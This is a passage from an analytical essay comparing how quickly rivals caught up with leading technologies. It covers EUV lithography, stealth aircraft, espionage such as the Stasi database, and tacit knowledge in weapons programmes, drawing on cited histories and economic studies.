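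ASML, a Dutch company, built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with it did not appear until 2019. Development cost billions of euros, and in 2012 three of ASML's largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought shares in the company and helped pay for the work. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, never brought an EUV machine to market. A new competitor would have to spend similar sums, find its own source of mirrors and share a market of only a few chipmakers, so no company has had a commercial reason to try.

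China has a strategic reason to build its own EUV machines. ASML has never sold one to a customer there, and the United States has pressed the Dutch government since 2018 to block such sales.

### SMIC's 7-nanometre chips

SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has had to use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. It prints the finest layers in several passes, each adding lines between those already there. This adds steps and chances for error, but it works. TSMC made its first "7-nanometre" chips, a trade name rather than a measurement, without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

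TSMC began volume production of those chips in 2018. By 2021 SMIC had used its version in a simple chip for mining bitcoin, and in August 2023 a far more complex one appeared in a Huawei phone. The lag was about three years for the first product and five for a phone processor. But by 2023 TSMC had used EUV to move on to two further generations.

SMIC did this largely with imported machines. Chinese factories had an estimated 343 immersion DUV systems by early 2026, according to Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?*. Liu (2026) argues in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that Chinese chipmakers can advance only so far with older equipment if they still can't get EUV machines and access to DUV tightens.

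China has begun making its own immersion lithography machines. ASML was selling such machines in the mid-2000s, about 20 years earlier. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that the programme is moving beyond prototypes towards limited commercial use. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) describes this as the possible start of a second supply chain.

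### China's EUV prototype

Chinese engineers in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters. It fills almost an entire factory floor. By December 2025 it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip.

Former ASML engineers built it, and the two sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Many were recently retired and born in China. Recruits received false names, and government programmes offered experts from abroad signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. The project also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while cameras filmed their desks.

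The Chinese government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The optics were the hardest part to copy because China could not get mirrors like those from Zeiss. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work for ASML, said progress would depend on whether the light source was powerful, reliable and clean enough.

In October 2026 a Chinese company showed a prototype light source and claimed that 90 percent of it was made in China. That figure doesn't resolve Koch's questions. Jo (2026) was also sceptical in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China still had very far to go, and that Chinese customers had little reason to develop their own machines while they could buy his. He has an interest in selling to them, but Chinese engine makers were also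 in less of a hurry to develop their own engines while they could buy from Russia.

Even if China makes working chips in 2030, it would still have to reach volume production, which requires machines that print well over 100 silicon discs an hour for months on end and align each layer to within a few nanometres. ASML took 18 years to go from a prototype to commercial chips. China should be faster because it knows the method works and has hired people who have done it before. But the Soviet chip programme took four years to go from a pilot line to production on a much simpler process.

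### The chip lags on three clocks

| Follower and milestone | Test to test | Service to service | Effort time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union behind the United States, SN51 chip | about 4 years (1961 to 1965) | 7 years (1962 to 1969) | about 3 years to a pilot line |
| Soviet Union behind the United States, IBM-compatible mainframe | unknown | 7 to 8 years | unknown |
| Soviet Union behind the United States, Intel 8080 | unknown | about 4 years (1974 to 1978) | unknown |
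| China behind Taiwan, 7-nanometre chip | unknown | 3 to 5 years (2018 to 2021 or 2023) | unknown |
| China behind the Netherlands, immersion DUV machine | unknown | about 20 years to the start of production (mid-2000s to 2026) | unknown |
| China behind the Netherlands, EUV machine | 24 years (2001 to 2025) | not yet matched | about 6 years from 2019 |

China's lag in 7-nanometre chips is several times shorter than its two lags in lithography because SMIC could buy most of its machines abroad.

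## Stealth aircraft and published Soviet physics

In 1962 a Soviet physicist published a method for calculating how radio waves scatter from sharp edges. American engineers used it to design aircraft that radar could barely detect, and they flew the first one in December 1977. Russia flew its first stealth fighter, now called the Su-57, in January 2010, and China flew the J-20 a year later.

### How large an aircraft looks to radar

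An aircraft's *radar cross-section* measures how strongly it sends a radar's signal back. Aronstein (1996), in *The Development and Application of Aircraft Radar Cross Section Prediction Methodology*, defines it by comparing the returning signal with the one that strikes the aircraft:

radar cross-section = 4π × distance² × (echo power per square metre at the radar ÷ signal power per square metre at the aircraft)

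Multiplying by the square of the distance corrects for how much the echo weakens on its way back, so the result describes only the aircraft. It is measured in square metres but need not match the aircraft's physical size. Engine intakes and cockpits, for example, reflect far more radar energy than their size suggests.

For a given radar:

detection range = K × (radar cross-section)^(1/4)

K combines the radar's power, antenna, wavelength and sensitivity. Because of the fourth root, halving the cross-section shortens the range by only 16 percent, and most designers in the early 1970s thought reducing it was not worth the effort. A thousandfold cut divides the range by about 5.6, so a radar that could detect the aircraft at 400 kilometres would detect it at 71. In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to reduce the range tenfold. That meant reducing the cross-section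 by a factor of 10,000 (Westwick, 2021, *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*).

### What Ufimtsev added

A radar wave drives electric currents in an aircraft's metal skin, and these currents emit waves of their own. On a large flat panel, the waves combine into one strong reflection, as in a mirror, and a designer can tilt the panel to direct the reflection away from the radar. At a sharp edge, the current can flow only along the edge, and this disturbance scatters waves in other directions, an effect called *diffraction*. Once a designer has dealt with the mirror reflections, diffraction is often the largest remaining echo.

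An older approximation, *physical optics*, treats each point on the skin as if it lay on an endless flat sheet. This works well in the middle of a panel and badly near an edge. In the 1890s the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld had found an exact solution for one simple shape, an infinitely long wedge. Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, calculated the difference between Sommerfeld's solution and the physical-optics answer for the same wedge. He then used this difference as a correction:

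scattered wave = physical-optics wave + a correction for each edge

In *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, Ufimtsev (1962) set out a way to estimate how radar waves scatter from metal bodies much larger than the wavelength. In the United States, Joseph Keller had developed another theory of diffraction, based on tracing rays. Keller's theory failed where a whole stretch of curved edge sent waves back to the radar in step, as the lip of a round engine intake can, but Ufimtsev's method still gave a usable answer there. Neither theory was exact, and Ufimtsev (2014) described methods of this kind in lecture slides as limited in accuracy but useful for estimates.

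The method suited an aircraft made of flat panels because a computer could calculate the reflection from each panel, add a correction for each straight edge and sum the results. Curved surfaces were much harder to calculate. According to Balloons to Drones' *#BookReview*, a review of Westwick's history of stealth, Lockheed's designers turned to flat panels because of the limits of their computer program.

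Diffraction theory also gave designers a rule for placing edges. A straight edge sends the strongest echo back when it lies at right angles to the radar beam, so designers should sweep edges well back and point them in as few directions as possible. Intuition had suggested avoiding straight edges, and in 1972–73 McDonnell Douglas designed a quiet attack aircraft whose leading and trailing edges were all curved. Aronstein points out that some part of its outline would have been at right angles to a radar beam from nearly any direction.

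### From Moscow to Have Blue

The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated Ufimtsev's book in September 1971 and made it available to American military aircraft companies. *History of Stealth Aircraft* (Greenspun, 2016) quotes a memoir by Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret projects division, the Skunk Works, about what followed. In April 1975 Denys Overholser, a mathematician and radar specialist, came to Rich's office with what Rich called the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough". Overholser explained that Ufimtsev had shown how to calculate the scattering from a wing's surface and from its edge, and how to combine the two. Overholser used the method in a computer program, Echo 1, that predicted the radar cross-section of a shape before anyone built it.

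Several companies took part in early studies for the Pentagon, but only Lockheed and Northrop came close to what the Pentagon wanted. In April 1976 both showed full-size models with much lower radar cross-sections than any earlier design. Lockheed won, and its prototype, Have Blue, first flew 20 months later. The shape was unstable in the air, so a computer had to make constant small corrections. Lockheed eventually lost both prototypes, but only after they had met the programme's goals. The production aircraft, the F-117, first flew in June 1981 and entered service in October 1983.

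### How much the book mattered

Rich got some details of the story wrong. He dated the book to nine years before Overholser's visit, and The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* repeated the resulting date of 1966. Rich also described the translation as recent, though it was more than three years old.

A more serious objection is that Lockheed's rival, Northrop, already knew the theory. Northrop had formed a radar physics group in the early 1960s, and its reports on work from the late 1960s and early 1970s cite Ufimtsev. In April 1974, a year before Overholser visited Rich, Kenneth Mitzner of Northrop published an extension of the method that covered directions Ufimtsev's version could not. Westwick writes that both teams used the theory, but that Northrop's in particular recognised it as a major breakthrough.

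Northrop lost the 1976 contest even though it had longer experience with the theory. Westwick argues that Lockheed won because it put its radar experts in charge, while Northrop let its aerodynamicists keep more influence and ended up with a compromise. Aronstein calls the result extremely close. Northrop later used its knowledge of the theory to design the curved B-2 bomber.

Westwick also credits two decades of Air Force support for research on radar scattering, including work at the universities of Michigan and Ohio State. A commenter on Greenspun's post recalled being taught in the 1990s that the Ohio State work, which built on Keller's theory, led to stealth. The comment is weak evidence of which research the stealth designers used, but Keller's theory did support the same rule about edges.

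The book probably saved American designers some time, since controlling diffraction was the main advance that separated Have Blue from earlier attempts. Without the book, they could have used Keller's theory and tested more models. Doing so would probably have delayed stealth by a few years at most, though this is a guess.

### Why the Soviet Union did not build one first

Ufimtsev published openly, which suggests that Soviet officials did not see his theory as the basis of a weapon. But they knew something about reducing radar cross-sections. Stepanov's *Antiradar Camouflage*, a Soviet book that American intelligence translated, covered ways of doing so and described the main American range for measuring cross-sections.

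The Soviet Union had less use for a stealth aircraft than the United States did. By Rich's count, the United States protected its bases with two types of anti-aircraft missile in 1975, while the Soviet Union had fifteen. Soviet-made missiles had shot down many Israeli aircraft in the 1973 war. American planners urgently needed a way past such defences, and Soviet planners had good reason to invest in more of them. Brow concludes that the Soviets had the scientific and industrial capacity to develop stealth but chose air defence instead.

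His evidence on capacity is weaker than his evidence on doctrine. He relies on the index he used for radar, on which the Soviet Union scored 0.16 to 0.17 in the 1980s and the United States 0.12 to 0.13. The index counts soldiers, military spending, steel, energy and population, which are a poor guide to whether a country can make good computers. Soviet copies of IBM mainframes came out seven to eight years after the originals, so a machine like those available to Lockheed in 1975 might have reached a Soviet design bureau in about 1983. A lag of that length could explain a late start but not a delay of three decades.

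Manufacturing would have been difficult too. Workers had to make panels to unusually fine tolerances and apply radar-absorbing materials whose properties changed with temperature and humidity. Kelly Johnson, Rich's predecessor, claimed that the Soviets could not have built Lockheed's SR-71 spy plane even from its blueprints because they could not work titanium well enough. That is hard to believe, since the Soviets built submarines with titanium hulls. General Groves made a similar claim about blueprints for the atomic bomb.

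The American government was also willing to pay for stealth. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* reports that in 1980 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, said annual funding was 100 times what it had been in 1977, when the government accelerated the programme.

### Secrecy and the Soviet collapse

The United States classified stealth at the highest level in 1976 and kept the F-117 secret until November 1988. But Westwick says the Soviets had known about the programme since 1975 because they read the American trade press. In 1980 the Pentagon announced that it was developing stealth aircraft.

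Secrecy did hide how well stealth worked. Alan Brown, a Lockheed designer whom Brow quotes, said that secrecy was partly meant to "deny an adversary the knowledge that a problem has been solved". Published estimates of the B-2's cross-section ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre. By the fourth-root rule, the corresponding detection ranges differ by a factor of about 47, which would have made it hard for Soviet planners to judge what they faced.

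American estimates of Soviet progress were uncertain too. In 1984 intelligence analysts thought that any Soviet programme was probably in its very early stages and would not put an aircraft into service before the 1990s. Two years later the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Stealth' Plane Believed Spotted* reported a newsletter's claim that satellites had seen a possible prototype, but no Soviet stealth fighter entered service. According to a 1988 CIA memo cited in The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*, the Soviets understood American stealth and had begun their own programme. The collapse of the Soviet Union then stalled it.

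In the Gulf War of 1991, F-117s flew 2 percent of the attack missions and hit nearly 40 percent of the strategic targets. After that, rivals could no longer doubt that stealth worked. Yet Russia began work on the Su-57 only in 2002, by Brow's account, and China began designing its stealth fighter at about the same time. Secrecy may have delayed them in the 1980s, but it cannot explain why they waited about eleven years after the war.

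### The lost F-117 and stolen data

In March 1999 Serbian forces shot down an F-117 that had been using the same routes for days. A former Croatian military chief claimed in 2011 that Chinese agents had bought pieces of it from local farmers. If so, China gained samples of American radar-absorbing material. The aircraft's shape would have been less useful, because its flat panels resulted from the computing limits of the 1970s, and both the J-20 and the Su-57 have curved surfaces.

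China also stole design data. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2016 to conspiring to steal information about American military aircraft, including fighters. The conspiracy began in 2008 and the J-20 flew less than three years later, so its designers must have settled most of its basic shape by 2008. The stolen data could have helped with later versions, and earlier thefts may have gone undiscovered. But neither the wreck nor the known thefts can explain why China started when it did.

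### Better air defences

Brow attributes the 1999 loss partly to poor planning, so he dates the end of the American advantage to 2002 instead, with the spread of layered air defences. He notes that China and Russia put more effort into these defences than into their own stealth aircraft.

Ufimtsev's method and the shaping of aircraft to deflect radar waves both assume that the aircraft is much larger than the radar's wavelength. Some early-warning radars use wavelengths of one to three metres, which are closer to the size of a tail fin, so shaping works less well against them. The Serbian battery reportedly first detected the F-117 with an old Soviet radar of this kind. Long waves give only a rough position, as they did for Britain's Chain Home, so the defenders still need another way to guide a missile to the target.

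The F-117 had been in service for fifteen and a half years before anyone shot one down, and that was the only one ever lost to enemy fire. A country with good air defences could reduce the value of stealth but not eliminate it.

### Three decades of difficulty or of delay

The Su-57 first flew 32 years after Have Blue, which flew in December 1977. Russia began work on the Su-57 only in 2002, so about 24 of those years had passed before its programme started. The remaining eight years are a better guide to how hard the aircraft was to develop. The United States took only about three years to get from its first studies to Have Blue, but Have Blue was a small, slow demonstrator, and the Su-57 is a supersonic fighter.

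This calculation leaves out any Soviet work in the 1980s. If that earlier programme counts as a serious attempt, the effort lasted more than 20 years, and the Soviet Union collapsed partway through. China's late start also does not show that it could have succeeded earlier. In the 1990s it was still learning to assemble Russian fighters under licence, and even the J-20 entered service without the Chinese engine meant for it. A government may also put off a project because it looks too hard, in which case the lack of effort is partly a result of the difficulty.

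Once China had a flying prototype, it moved quickly. The J-20 entered service about six years after its first flight, while the American F-22 took 15 years from the first flight of its prototype. The long lag therefore reflects Soviet priorities, Russian poverty and China's late industrial rise more than the time a capable country needs to build a stealth aircraft.

### The stealth lags on three clocks

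| Follower and milestone | Test to test | Service to service | Effort time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia behind the United States, first stealth aircraft | 32 years 1 month (December 1977 to January 2010) | 37 years 2 months (October 1983 to December 2020) | about 8 years from 2002 |
| China behind the United States, first stealth aircraft | 33 years 1 month (December 1977 to January 2011) | about 34 years (October 1983 to 2017) | about 10 years from the early 2000s |
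| Russia behind the United States, supersonic stealth fighter | about 19 years (1990 to 2010) | about 15 years (2005 to 2020) | about 8 years from 2002 |
| China behind the United States, supersonic stealth fighter | about 20 years (1990 to 2011) | about 12 years (2005 to 2017) | about 10 years from the early 2000s |

The Russian service date marks the delivery of a single production aircraft. All four rows also depend on the J-20 and Su-57 being stealthy enough to count, which outsiders cannot check because the aircraft's true radar cross-sections are secret.

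## Which channels closed the gaps

Knowing that a rival had spies is little help in predicting its lag. Soviet agents stole the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy four years after the first American test. Chinese agents stole American aircraft data, but China flew its first stealth fighter 33 years after the United States flew one.

The table lists the main pairings from the eight cases. An asterisk marks a figure that depends on a disputed milestone or starting date.

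| Technology | Leader / rival | Test to test | Service to service | Effort time | Main channels | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States / Soviet Union | 4 years 1 month | about 6 years* | 4 years* | Espionage, captured uranium, independent work | Fissile material |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States / Soviet Union | 3 years* | 6-month Soviet lead* | 5 years 9 months* | Independent work | The two-stage idea |
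| Microwave radar | Britain / Germany | 3 years 1 month to 3 years 3 months | about 3 years | 1 to 3 months (valve only) | Captured hardware | Decision to start, then factory capacity |
| Derwent V jet engine | Britain / Soviet Union | 2 years 7 months | about 2 years | about 1 year | Sale | Heat-resistant alloy |
| Stealth-fighter engine | United States / China | about 25 years* | about 20 years* | about 25 years | Earlier licences, espionage, independent work | Making turbine blades |
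| V-2 type rocket | Germany / Soviet Union | 6 years | 6 years 2 months | 2 years 5 months | Captured hardware and people | Factories and materials |
| ICBM | Soviet Union / United States | 1 year 3 months* | 2-month American lead | 3 years 10 months | Independent work, earlier German captures | Government commitment |
| Point-contact transistor | United States / Britain | about 8 months | about 1 year | 6 weeks* | Publication, then licence with training | Consistent production |
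| SN51 chip | United States / Soviet Union | about 4 years | 7 years | about 3 years | Specimen, independent work | Factory yield |
| EUV machine | Netherlands / China | 24 years | not yet matched | about 6 years | Recruited people, salvaged parts | Optics |
| Stealth aircraft | United States / Russia | 32 years 1 month* | 37 years 2 months* | about 8 years* | Independent work | Priority and money |
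| Stealth aircraft | United States / China | 33 years 1 month* | about 34 years* | about 10 years* | Independent work, espionage | Late industrial development |

Some of the lags marked with an asterisk depend heavily on the choice of milestone. The hydrogen bomb lag falls to nine months if any large thermonuclear test counts, and the ICBM lag falls to four months if a short first flight counts. The stealth lags fall to about 20 years if the milestone is a supersonic fighter.

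Most of Russia's lag in stealth aircraft and Germany's lag in microwave radar came before either country began serious work. Stolen drawings can shorten a development effort, but a channel can shorten the delay before that effort begins only by leading a government to start sooner.

### What each channel delivered

The easiest thing for a rival to learn is usually that a technology works, because the leader shows this by using it. That knowledge helps most when the rival has capable engineers but has not committed the money. Hiroshima turned a small Soviet project into a crash programme, and the bomber wreck near Rotterdam led Germany to restart its work on microwave radar. The Gulf War also showed publicly that stealth worked, but Russia and China waited about eleven years before starting their own stealth fighters.

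Learning which approach to take can help a rival more than a full set of drawings. Soviet physicists had ruled out the cheaper route to an atomic bomb until intelligence reports corrected them in 1943. Espionage then misled them about the hydrogen bomb, because Fuchs had left Los Alamos before anyone there found the right approach. A spy can't pass on what the leader hasn't discovered yet, and the rival may not be able to tell which stolen ideas will work.

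Designs and specimens speed up the first working copy much more than they speed up production. British firms copied the transistor in six weeks but took about four years to start producing it. The Soviet Union took four years to get from a pilot line for the SN51 chip to a working factory. Measuring the gap from test to test therefore overstates how much copying helped. Specimens helped most when the rival's factories could already make nearly everything in them, as with the Derwent engine, where one alloy was the main obstacle. They helped least with modern turbine blades and chips, whose quality depends on steps that leave little trace in the finished product.

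Trained people can supply some of those missing steps. RCA trained Taiwanese engineers in its own factories, and their pilot plant was making chips a year after Taiwan bought the licence. Former ASML engineers seem to have been indispensable to China's EUV prototype. But trained people also need equipment and some authority. Britain's Los Alamos veterans came home to a country without the necessary factories, and Gröttrup's rocket engineers spent years designing missiles that nobody would let them build.

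Plant and materials help most when the rival already knows how to use them. SMIC matched TSMC's 7-nanometre chips within five years using mostly imported machines, while China's own lithography machines remained about two decades behind. However, the Soviet Union bought a complete Japanese memory factory and ran it at less than 5 percent of capacity. China bought the rights and machinery for the Spey engine but took decades to produce a homegrown version.

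A channel changes the date a rival catches up only if it provides something the rival lacks, arrives in time, and speeds up the part of the project that would otherwise finish last. The known thefts of American fighter data came too late to explain when China's J-20 first flew. The Smyth Report came in time for the Soviet bomb but mostly repeated what spies had already sent. Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb was new and came early, but it may not have sped up the part of the Soviet project that finished last.

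### How quickly companies learn each other's secrets

Eight famous cases can't show how fast information usually spreads. A survey of 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries, published by the economist Edwin Mansfield in 1985, found that rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a product or process within 12 to 18 months, on average. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

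These figures come from companies, which may not notice when a secret gets out, so secrets may have leaked faster than the figures show. The figures also measure what rivals knew, which may be far ahead of what they could make. But if detailed information typically spreads within a year or so, a lag of five or ten years must have other causes, such as a lack of manufacturing skill, money or interest. Government secrets can leak just as quickly. A summary of Britain's MAUD report on the atomic bomb reached Moscow within months.

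Much of this information passes between engineers who know each other. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed 294 middle managers in the American steel industry. In the previous year, 85 percent of them had received a request for technical information from someone at another firm, and 83 percent had supplied some. In one case, a superintendent who could not get a new casting machine to work phoned a colleague at a direct competitor, who helped him solve the problem.

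Mansfield called such exchanges leakage, but Schrader found that managers tended to trade information in their employers' interests. They expected favours in return, and they had reason to hold back anything that would lose their own firm an advantage. If managers do hold such information back, the most important secrets probably take longer to spread than the averages Mansfield reported.

Information seems to spread more slowly through publication than through gossip, at least when measured by whether anyone uses it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to track how ideas moved through the American economy. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation shows that someone has built on an idea, which takes longer than hearing about it. This fits the cases of radar and stealth, in which useful papers were in print for years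 before anyone used them to build a weapon.

### East Germany's spies in the West

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants sent from the West. It lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) used the items' keywords to match them to one or more of 16 industries. About two thirds of the matched items concerned office machines, computers and electronics.

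The two economists then compared this flow with *total factor productivity*, a measure of how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. In simplified form, they estimated:

change in the West–East productivity gap over three years = b × (items of intelligence ÷ industry's output) + other influences

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity. The other influences include the initial gap, patent applications on both sides, and lasting differences between industries. The estimate of b was −0.049 for each item per million euros of output. One standard deviation was 1.4 items per million euros, according to *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics. An increase of that size would narrow the gap by about 6.9 percentage points.

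This result could be misleading if the Stasi sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only the variation in information that they could predict from where informants already worked in 1970. They also tried using the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects than the original one. Glitz and Meyersson then checked 18 other developed countries, which had not received the Stasi's information, and found no general link between the spying and those countries' productivity.

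The overall benefit was modest, and the evidence for its size is weaker than the evidence that spying helped at all. In 1989 West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry, and without the spying it would have been about 3.1 times as productive. In the version published in 2020, Glitz and Meyersson estimated a larger effect. Without espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 percent lower, or about 30 percent of the West German level instead of the roughly 35 percent implied by the earlier figures.

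East Germany fell further behind in electronics even though the sector was the Stasi's main target. The West's productivity in the sector rose from 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, and without espionage it would have reached about 6.6 times. Soviet chipmakers also stole a great deal and remained years behind.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of items. Stasi evaluators gave their top grade to less than 3 percent of items, and these had by far the largest estimated effect. Low-graded items also seemed to help, while those in the second-highest grade did not. Spying also worked better in industries where East Germany was already close to the West. This fits the Soviet atomic programme, where physicists could use stolen reports because their own research was well advanced.

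### Whether spying displaced research

Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer East German patents, while West German patenting did not change. Glitz and Meyersson take this as evidence that spying displaced East Germany's own research. In their simulations, if the spying had stopped, extra domestic research would have made up roughly a quarter of the lost productivity. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, though, because engineers adapting a stolen design may work just as hard and have little to patent.

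The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the Stasi's programme a failure because its secrecy clashed with the openness that research needs, and because it drew money away from East Germany's own innovation. Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success. The disagreement is partly about aims, since stolen technology can raise a factory's output without helping a country to take the lead. Stolen technology also takes time to arrive. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and it received part of what it had requested between May and September 1988.

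Recent thefts from American companies seem to have hurt the victims more than they helped the recipient countries. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) covers 164 publicly disclosed incidents, and China was the beneficiary in 80 percent of them. Within five years of a successful theft, the targeted firms' revenue and research spending had fallen by about 40 percent. Firms that spies targeted without success had no such decline. American exports in the affected industries fell by 60 percent over a decade, but Chinese exports showed no net gain.

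A fall of 60 percent across whole industries seems too large to blame on individual thefts, and disclosed cases may be unusually serious. Exports are also a poor guide to whether China matched a technology for its own use. But if theft leads victims to cut their research, it could shorten a rival's lag by slowing the leader, even if the rival learns little from what it stole.

### The lag without espionage

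A rival that loses one channel may get the same information through another, or do more research of its own. This limits how much time any channel can save:

time saved ≤ date the information would otherwise have arrived − date it did arrive

The limit for the existence of plutonium is 29 months, because the Smyth Report would have revealed it anyway. The report left out the bomb's design, so there is no such limit for the design.

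The usual estimates imply that without espionage the Soviet Union would have tested an atomic bomb five to six years after the United States, or about seven at most. The evidence for other cases doesn't support even a rough estimate like this. The hydrogen bomb lag would probably have been close to three years even without espionage, since the spies supplied no workable design. The Pentagon credited stolen equipment with cutting the Western lead in microelectronics by about six years, but it was comparing the lead at two dates, and other things also changed between them.

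Most rivals used several channels at once, and the time each one saved can't simply be added up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that spies brought the Soviet bomb design forward from 1951 to 1949, and that captured uranium brought the plutonium forward from 1950 to 1949. The bomb is ready only when both are:

| | With captured uranium | Without captured uranium |
|---|---|---|
| With spies | 1949 | 1950 |
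| Without spies | 1951 | 1951 |

Removing the spies delays the bomb by two years and removing the captured uranium delays it by one, but removing both delays it by only two. The credit each channel gets therefore depends on which is counted first. The uranium saves a year with the spies' help but nothing without it, because the design then isn't ready until 1951. Averaging the two orders would give the spies a year and a half and the uranium six months, though this is only a rule for sharing credit.

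The real channels were even harder to separate, because they affected one another. The spies' reports changed how the Soviets planned to use their uranium, and Soviet physicists needed their own earlier research to understand the reports. Better archives could improve the dates in such a table, but they would not show how much each channel shortened the gap.

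## Features that go with short and long lags

British firms copied the transistor within weeks, while China spent about 25 years on an engine for its stealth fighter. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have proposed several features of the technology or the rival that might explain such differences. If one of these features reliably predicted lags, forecasters could use it to estimate a lag before it ended.

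### Seven possible predictors

- Whether the rival lacks an idea or a plant. A hint can supply a missing idea in a day, but a factory takes years to build even for people who have the plans.
- Complexity and tacit knowledge. More parts leave more mistakes to find, and tacit skills take time to acquire.
- Cost relative to the rival's means. A project can't finish sooner than its total cost divided by what the rival can spend each year.
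- How much a demonstration reveals. Anyone who hears of a nuclear explosion knows that the bomb works, but a new radar may operate for months before the enemy notices it.
- Whether a rival can learn from a specimen. Soviet engineers could learn more from a 1940s jet engine than from a chip.
- How fast the target moves. The leader may have replaced a product by the time a rival has copied it.
- How badly the rival wants the technology. This affects when it starts and what it will give up to finish.

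A moving target matters most to a rival that wants to draw level rather than reach a fixed milestone:

time to draw level = current gap in years ÷ (rival's speed − 1)

A rival's speed is how many years of the leader's progress the rival covers in one year. A rival six years behind needs 12 years to catch up at a speed of 1.5, and at a speed of 1 it stays six years behind.

### Tacit knowledge in bomb design

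The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), that written physics is probably not enough to build an atomic bomb. The first plan for Los Alamos, in 1942, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Britain made a similar mistake, even though it had people who had worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 it planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by early 1952 its programme employed more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on the weapon.

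MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer models could not replace judgement, which they had gained by working with experienced colleagues and watching tests. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to make this claim. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny this claim, and none of the computer specialists claimed that their models were enough.

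Every later bomb programme that the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi could date seems to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project. American officials said China gave Pakistan a complete bomb design, yet Pakistan still needed several years to master it. These durations are weak evidence about design skill, because the later countries also had to make their own fissile material and often had less money. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can use them to calculate how many months design takes.

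The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, is a better comparison because it could draw on the national stock of fissile material. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that its designers had everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. Even this case is ambiguous, because the designers had deliberately tried something new.

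Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a programme, but makes it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He also points out that skills gradually get built into equipment. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, a laboratory typically depended on one technician who could make it work, but later laboratories could buy a machine. A country that starts late may therefore need less tacit knowledge than an early one, if suppliers will sell it the equipment.

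Skills can also disappear. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, Mackenzie and Spinardi suggested that if designers died without training successors, a country would have to relearn much of the work. A leader that stops building could therefore lose part of its lead.

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that tacit knowledge mattered less in going from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, partly because most later countries took that step faster than the United States had. But those countries also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which may help explain their speed.

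### Whether weapons have become harder to copy

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become harder to copy since the late nineteenth century because they are so much more complex, despite easier trade, travel and communication. Scholars of international relations have generally assumed the opposite, that latecomers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can use the leader's research without paying for it.

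Andrea Gilli told the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady that an imitator now needs a much more advanced industrial and scientific base just to use foreign designs. The know-how is also spread across thousands of people, so recruiting or kidnapping one engineer no longer helps much. Stolen designs may be out of date or omit how to make a material. His brother Mauro added that even a perfect part can corrode early if the part next to it has different electrical properties.

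Simple arithmetic suggests why putting the parts together gets harder as their number grows. If any two parts might affect each other:

possible pairs = number of parts × (number of parts − 1) ÷ 2

A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that could affect each other, and one with 1,000 parts has 499,500. Most parts of an aircraft never affect each other, so these counts overstate how many interactions its engineers must manage, but modern aircraft also depend on software that connects their systems. The F-22 fighter has about 1.7 million lines of code, and the newer F-35 has about 5.6 million.

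The Gillis compared two attempts to match a leading weapon. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with far more heavy guns than earlier ones, in December 1906, and Germany commissioned its first comparable ship in October 1909. China's J-20 entered service about 12 years after the F-22. The Gillis chose China partly because it should have been an easy case for the view that copying has become easier. China had foreign investment, access to foreign technology through trade, and a large espionage effort.

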